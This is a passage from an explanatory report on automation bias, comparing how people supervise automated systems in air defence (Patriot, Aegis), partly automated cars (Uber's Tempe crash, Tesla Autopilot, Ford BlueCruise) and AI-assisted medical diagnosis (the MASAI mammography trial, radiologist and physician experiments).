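Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, which has similar functions. Aegis can identify threats and leave the firing to the crew, or fire by itself at targets that meet set conditions unless someone stops it. However, the Navy gives people more of the work than the Army does. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's policies favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy's favoured human ones.

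The worst accident involving Aegis happened despite a doctrine that favoured human decisions. In 1988, while fighting Iranian vessels, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending and took it for a military aircraft. They would have done better to rely on the system more. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* attributes their error largely to extreme stress. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead lists both this accident and the Patriot incidents as cases of flawed software development. If that is right, the difference in doctrine matters less.

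The doctrines may also be less different than they look. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote as evidence of scepticism warns that IFF may malfunction and recommends sending aircraft to look. But it also says crews must assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and there is no correct response. Under that rule, a crew would have treated the Tornado as an enemy too.

A more recent case weakens the contrast further. On 22 December 2024, after an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down as it approached its aircraft carrier. Both crew members ejected safely. The ship's second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy's investigation found that the ship's IFF had failed without the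 sailors on duty knowing. The data link with other units was also unreliable, and crew members did not hear or did not heed calls to cease fire.

Investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible, because the information he had, taken as a whole, did not justify firing. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. In its summary, the U.S. Navy emphasises too little joint training and a crew that did not challenge decisions forcefully enough. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. The Navy later found related IFF software problems on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

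The comparison suggests that an organisation can give people very different roles around similar machines, but it can't show which doctrine is safer. The Army used Patriot against ballistic missiles in crowded airspace, while the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle at sea. Nobody has compared how many friendly tracks each system handled, how often its crews overruled it or how often they were right to do so. Comparing accidents also leaves out the wrong identifications that crews caught in time.

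### Knowledge of AI and the willingness to follow it

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

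Participants with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was, how much participants trusted AI in general and whether the researchers had described the aid as highly competent. A short introduction to a system might therefore make its users more likely to follow it blindly, which would fit what Hawley says about Patriot training. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and perhaps in other ways, instead of teaching some of them about it. The participants were also members of the public who risked nothing by waiting, unlike a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar.

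### Human review of targets in recent wars

Investigators of the Patriot and *Gettysburg* incidents could question the crews and reconstruct their decisions. Much less is known for certain about newer software that helps armies choose people and buildings to attack. Israel's armed forces confirm that they use such tools in Gaza to help intelligence analysts, but dispute accounts of how carefully people review the results.

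The best-known account is *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on testimony from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One source said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. If this is accurate, the check could not catch the system's error when it had marked the wrong man.

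The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Neither the existence of that requirement nor the testimony of six people establishes how often analysts ignored it under pressure.

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported further errors, again relying partly on unnamed officers. In one case, software mistranslated an Arabic word, and the person checking the translation missed the mistake until another officer noticed it. The military said that analysts examine AI-assisted targets independently, together with senior officers. To judge between these accounts, an outside investigator would need records of how long each review took, what evidence the reviewer opened and how many proposed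 targets were rejected.

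## Drivers supervising partly automated cars

Pilots and missile crews are trained to supervise automation, but most car owners start doing it without training. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise steer within the lane, hold a set speed and slow down for traffic. The driver has to watch the road and take over when the system meets something it can't handle, often with no warning. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale of automation from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the car monitors the road itself, and the driver only has to respond when it prompts them.

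With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the machine steps in if she fails to brake. A Level 2 car reverses these roles, and the person may have had nothing to do for hours when the machine fails and she has to step in. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, expects people who take their hands off the wheel to stop paying attention to driving too, according to WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026).

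### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental system meant to drive set routes by itself. During tests, an employee sat behind the wheel to step in if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

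| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
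| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and its earlier positions. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, so it did not predict that she would keep walking across the road. Uber also had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although operators met such pedestrians routinely and were trained by Uber to watch for them.

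By the time the software recognised the emergency, avoiding the woman would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed a one-second delay in which the software could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. The car did not signal to the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It would not do so merely to soften the impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

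Volvo's emergency braking might have saved her, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In a British test that recreated the crash on a closed course, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

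Without these safeguards, safety depended on the operator. She had put her phone in the centre console before leaving the garage, and her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and still avoid the collision.

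Her experience on earlier trips is a likelier explanation for this than vigilance fading over a long shift, since the show was already playing when the car reached the public road. She had completed the same loop 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB described her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency, and it can be both. A person steering by hand who looked away for 26.5 seconds would probably have left the road, but in this car nothing happened to discourage her from looking away again.

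### How Uber supervised its operators

Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each Uber test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and supplied a tablet that simplified the recording. This let the company run more cars, but the job now sometimes required the driver to look away from the road.

Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash. Her record was clean, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

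The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. When testing resumed that December, Uber put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. A second person does not guarantee better monitoring, as the laboratory experiments with pairs showed, but can at least see if the driver is watching television.

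### What the Autopilot investigation found

Owners of Level 2 cars usually have no supervisor. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes in which it was allegedly in use. Autopilot did not cause all of these crashes, although people often quote the total as if it had. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators set aside 165 crashes because another vehicle was at fault, 131 because the evidence was unclear and 81 because Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged. Another 112 involved Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still needs supervision, or fell into a miscellaneous group.

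In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the Tesla ran into a vehicle, person or object in its path. All 14 deaths that NHTSA counted were in this group. In another 145, the car lost grip, for instance on a wet road. In the other 111, the driver seems to have turned the wheel and switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. Airline crews make the same kind of mode error, but they have more time to notice it. Investigators studied 55 of the 111 crashes in detail and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

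For 109 of the collisions with something ahead, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% steered equally late or not at all. A driver who looked up and braked in time would not be in these files, so the percentages don't measure how attentive Autopilot users are in general. But they rule out the explanation that most of these hazards appeared too suddenly for anyone to react.

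NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and found that it placed unusually few limits on its use and had weak checks on the driver. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought this discouraged drivers from staying involved in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much.

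### The recall and later investigations

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. To fix this, a software update would add more checks on the driver. Teslarati reported that drivers who repeatedly failed to show sustained attention would lose the use of automatic steering. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

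In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, after finding 20 crashes of the same three kinds in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes in about four months is a lower rate than the 216 NHTSA found in the year to August 2023. But the cars did not all receive the update at once, and crash reports can arrive late, so this is weak evidence that the recall helped.

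CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in March 2026 the regulator moved an investigation of Full Self-Driving, covering about 3.2 million cars, to the stage that usually precedes a recall. The concern is that the system may fail to detect when conditions such as glare or fog impair its cameras, and so fail to warn the driver. Drivers can hardly be expected to compensate for a loss of vision that the car doesn't report. Since October 2025, NHTSA has also been examining whether the system breaks traffic laws, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026).

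People sometimes blame these systems for crashes they did not cause. After a Tesla killed a woman in her Texas home in 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

### The Florida verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in additional damages.

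Tesla warns drivers that they must supervise Autopilot at all times and remain responsible for the car. It said that McGee was entirely to blame, and argued that carmakers don't "insure the world against harm" by reckless drivers. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to cancel the award or limit the punitive part to about $128 million, three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026).

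Tesla has settled several other cases before trial, including one over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the car's driver. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge in that case had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. The terms are confidential, and a settlement doesn't establish who was right.

The jury's decision to divide the blame is easier to defend than either side's position. McGee chose to look for his phone while the car was moving at 62 mph. But a company that designs a system to need constant supervision can foresee that some drivers won't supervise it, and the company also chooses the system's name and how it monitors drivers.

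### How long a takeover takes

A warning tells a driver to take over, but she still needs time to look, understand and act. Suppose a stationary obstacle comes into view *T* seconds ahead of a car travelling at speed *v*, and the driver brakes with deceleration *a*. To stop in time, she has to start braking within

*T* − *v*/(2*a*)

seconds. At 70 mph with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the second term is about 2.2 seconds. An obstacle visible for five seconds therefore leaves her 2.8 seconds to react. If it is visible for only two, she can't stop in time, although she may be able to steer around it or reduce the force of the impact.

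The Tempe records contain two takeovers by the same operator. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She was in no danger then and may have had no reason to hurry. In the crash, she began steering about one second after looking up. She began braking about 1.7 seconds after looking up, by which time the car had hit the woman. One operator can't represent all drivers, but even her faster reaction would have used up much of the 2.8 seconds.

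A driver who is looking away from the road loses part of the time available to react. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds. During the longest, which lasted 6.9 seconds, the car could have reached an obstacle that had been visible for only five seconds. Pilots who take over at cruising altitude, as on flight 447, have more time than drivers to recover from being out of the loop.

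### Hands-on-wheel checks and cameras

Before the recall, Autopilot mainly checked for attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. But someone can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, and NHTSA found that drivers had met Tesla's requirements and crashed anyway.

A camera can monitor attention more directly by checking where the driver is looking. Ford's BlueCruise uses one because it allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away. The NTSB concluded that over-reliance had contributed to both crashes and that the monitoring had failed to detect glances away from the road, according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*.

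Better detection alone would not have solved the problem. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the driver in the Texas crash received two alerts to watch the road about 30 seconds before impact but was distracted by the navigation system. The driver in Philadelphia was drunk and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. A system that slowed the car when the driver ignored alerts would depend less on the driver's cooperation. Ford points out that investigators found no equipment failures in BlueCruise and says that it does not replace the driver's attention.

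Crash investigations can reveal gaps in a monitoring system, but they can't measure how many lapses of attention it corrects. They are also a poor guide to whether attention declines as owners get used to a car. To measure either, researchers have to record the same drivers on ordinary trips from their first week with the car, preferably with different kinds of monitoring assigned at random.

### Why crash rates per mile mislead

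Tesla's published crash rates usually count only crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed. NHTSA found that airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that police reported in 2021. If a carmaker counted only airbag crashes and compared its rate with the national rate for all police-reported crashes, average cars would appear more than five times as safe as they are.

Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids that mistake but still compares different kinds of driving. Drivers tend to use such systems on motorways, which have few junctions or pedestrians, and can switch them off when conditions become difficult. Separately, a count limited to systems active at the moment of impact would leave out crashes that follow an accidental override, or blame them on manual driving, because the automatic steering is off by the time the car crashes.

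Comparisons between manufacturers can be unfair to Tesla because its cars report many crashes automatically, while most of the competitors that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customer reports. However, a Tesla can't report a crash if its antenna breaks or it has no mobile signal. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla crash reports that had arrived months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection fault that it had since fixed, according to NHTSA (2025).

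Ford says its customers have driven a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). The US has no federal requirement for such systems to record crash data, so nobody can be sure how many crashes happened over those miles. Even a complete count would measure the car and driver together, so a low crash rate could mean that the automation rarely makes a dangerous mistake or that drivers usually catch its mistakes. Telling the two apart would require a record of when drivers stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

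## Doctors who see the computer's opinion

Medical researchers can measure a decision aid's effect more directly than crash statistics allow, by randomly assigning patients to doctors who use one or to doctors who don't. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists found more breast cancers with AI and had fewer mammogram readings to do. But in smaller experiments on the same task, radiologists did much worse on the images the AI got wrong.

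### The Swedish screening trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and recall her for further tests if they suspect cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared this method with reading supported by an AI system called Transpara. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one method or the other.

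*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists worked with Transpara, an AI system that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

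| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years after the last scheduled one. Sensitivity is the number of cancers that screening found as a share of all cancers, including interval cancers. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

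With AI support, radiologists recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so the number of false alarms hardly changed. They also did about 44% less reading. But reading one screening examination takes only 30 to 60 seconds, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norwegian breast centres, concluded that even halving this reading would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload.

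Interval cancers are the better test of whether the AI caused harm, since most examinations in the AI group had only one reader, who already knew that the risk score was not in the top tenth. If this had led radiologists to overlook many cancers, more interval cancers should have surfaced over the next two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 12% fewer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described this as "fewer missed cancer cases", but chance could explain the difference, since the true rate could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did.

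The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared there afterwards, so the known totals were 420 and 355. Because the researchers assigned the women at random, the standard group probably still had several dozen more undetected cancers than the AI group after two years. Some of these would turn up at a later screening, when they might be harder to treat, but others might never cause symptoms. Finding a harmless cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment she doesn't need.

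Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, which is somewhat reassuring. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for mortality. If she is right, the trial is stronger evidence that AI support is safe than that it saves lives.

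Studies in other countries also found more cancers with AI, though they did not assign women at random. The German rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports rates of 5.70 with AI and 5.01 without in Korea, where a single radiologist reads each examination.

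All these results are totals, which don't show what radiologists did when the AI gave a cancer a low score or marked healthy tissue, because such cases are a small part of routine screening. To study them, researchers have to collect the AI's errors or invent some.

### When the suggested rating is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had produced it, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

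| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that this surprised him. When the suggested rating was too high, the inexperienced group followed it significantly more than either of the other groups did.

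The drop of about 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists probably overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with unaided reading. Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists reach 79.7%, and they would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions even unaided. The experiment also made the system wrong in 30% of the test cases, and no patient was at risk. It showed that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but it did not measure how often this happens at work.

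Experience may protect doctors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries, on scans where the AI sometimes raised a false alarm. Inexperienced readers rated the false-alarm scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI.

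Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert, so the label "AI" may not be what persuades doctors. In the cooperation game described earlier, however, only advice labelled as coming from an AI had a significant effect. The players had no professional reason to defer to a human expert, whereas doctors regularly ask colleagues for a second opinion.

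### When the AI misses a cancer

A false rating leads to commission errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) also studied omission errors, using real AI output. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read them again with an AI system that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cases where it raised a false alarm.

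On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. Readers also looked at fewer points per second in these cases with the AI, 0.44 instead of 0.47. That change is too small to explain much by itself, but it is consistent with readers searching less thoroughly when no mark appeared over the cancer.

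When the AI raised false alarms, however, readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% of the women rather than 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided. Two did so with the AI, although it displayed three marks. The researchers think that readers can dismiss false marks, but the marks on this image had scores of only 10 and 35 out of 100. These low scores may have reassured the readers, in which case they were relying on the AI here too.

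The experiment was small, and all the readers had the AI in the second round. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers also had little experience with AI. Still, the main finding is not new. Computer programs marked mammograms long before the current AI systems, and Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that readers were less likely to find a cancer when such a program had failed to mark it.

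Another eye-tracking study suggests that the same habit can help or harm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI. The researchers did not deliberately include many cases that the AI got wrong. With the AI, radiologists looked closely at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the area with the cancer. They also got better at distinguishing cancers from healthy tissue, rising from 0.93 to 0.97 on the standard measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

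Concentrating on the marked areas works when the marks are in the right place, but it takes attention away from unmarked cancers. If a reader searches less where the AI has marked nothing, she is least likely to catch the cancers it missed. This weakens the common argument that a person and an AI system will catch each other's mistakes. Five radiology societies also question that argument in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

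### How a harmful error can coexist with an overall gain

MASAI and the experiments on errors are compatible as long as the AI seldom misses a cancer. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the AI fails to flag, *d* the resulting fall in readers' sensitivity to those cancers, and *g* the rise in their sensitivity to the cancers it does flag. Readers find more cancers overall if (1 − *m*)*g* > *md*, or

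*g* > *d* × *m*/(1 − *m*).

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies with 447,676 screening examinations, gives a rough value for *m*. When the AI flagged about a tenth of healthy women, it missed roughly 1.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Doctors found about 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI's standard group, counting interval cancers. If the AI missed 1.2 of those 6.7 cancers, *m* would be about 18%.

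Suppose the readers' sensitivity to the cancers the AI misses falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the British experiment. They would then overlook about 0.38 more cancers per 1,000 women (1.2 × 0.32). To make up for this, their sensitivity to the 5.5 cancers per 1,000 that the AI flags would have to rise by about seven points. In the British test set, where the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, it would have to rise by 17 points. If the AI missed only 5% of cancers, a rise of less than two points would be enough.

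This estimate is rough. The review's range of 0.6 to 2.6 missed cancers per 1,000 would put the required gain anywhere between 3 and 20 points, and ten readers are too few to determine *d* precisely. MASAI's result doesn't depend on these assumptions, because its 338 cancers already exclude any that radiologists overlooked because of the AI. But a woman whose cancer the AI doesn't mark may be worse off than if her radiologist had read alone, even in a programme that finds more cancers overall.

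According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues want AI vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding marks. Judging by the review's figures, lowering the AI's warning threshold would not achieve both. At a much lower threshold, missed cancers fell from about 1.2 to 0.2 per 1,000 examinations, but the AI flagged 72% of healthy women instead of 11%. Readers can't give special attention to a warning that appears on most images. In the British experiment, they also took longer when there were more marks, 34 seconds with four or more compared with 25 with none.

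Hospitals also cannot assume that error rates will be low. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff had not recognised how inaccurate it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. A mammography system can become less accurate after an update to its software or to the X-ray machine. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna whom Hall quotes, therefore recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on images representative of its own patients.

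### Physicians with a language model

A mark on a mammogram directs a radiologist to something she can inspect, whereas a language model offers a diagnosis in fluent prose, often for a patient whose symptoms fit several diseases. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half could use only conventional resources, such as reference works, and the others could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Experts then graded each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the answers came from.

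The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two points, with a range from four points worse to eight points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

The physicians would presumably have scored far higher if they had simply copied the model's answers, so they seem to have relied on it too little. The trial did not test why. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them.

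GPT-4 is an old model, and its successors might score higher on the same cases. A higher score alone would not solve the problem, because the physicians already had access to a model that did much better than they did and gained little from it. Physicians may have become better at using such systems since then, but only a new trial could show this. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and names the GPT-4 trial as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with and without a model. He selected studies by judgement rather than exhaustively, so there may be others.

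He does describe a later trial on the opposite problem, by Qazi and colleagues. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases and could consult a language model when they wished. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions for three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the group that received the suggestions unchanged.

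Wrong advice evidently still influenced these physicians after the course. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. An AI system that is dangerously wrong in half of its cases is also far worse than one a hospital would knowingly use, so the trial provides little evidence of how often such errors mislead physicians in practice.

Physicians who can't easily tell good advice from bad can make both mistakes. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked area in seconds, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis may require much the same reasoning as reaching one alone. This fits Lyell and Coiera's earlier finding that people trust an aid's output more readily when it is hard to verify. But easily checked marks are not enough, as the British readers showed, because a cancer the AI misses has no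 mark to check.

### Reading first and seeing the AI second

MASAI's radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning on the marks. This order should reduce omission errors, because a radiologist who has already searched both breasts can't cut the search short when no mark appears. The protection was only partial, since she could see the risk score beforehand, and a low score such as 2 might reassure her as much as the absence of marks. She might also search less carefully if she knew the marks were coming. Every radiologist in the AI group had the same instructions, so the trial can't show whether the order contributed to its good results.

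Doctors who read a case before seeing the AI's opinion can still abandon a correct answer, as some of Rosbach's pathologists did. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why doctors change their minds. Radiologists in training rated mammograms, saw the AI's opinion and could then revise their ratings. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they kept their rating but became surer of it, the main reason was trust in the AI rather than a new finding in the image.

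Another option is to hide the AI's opinion until the radiologists have finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything. A high score could draw attention to a cancer they had both missed, but a low score could not affect their search. But both radiologists still read every examination, so this arrangement gives up the savings that MASAI achieved.

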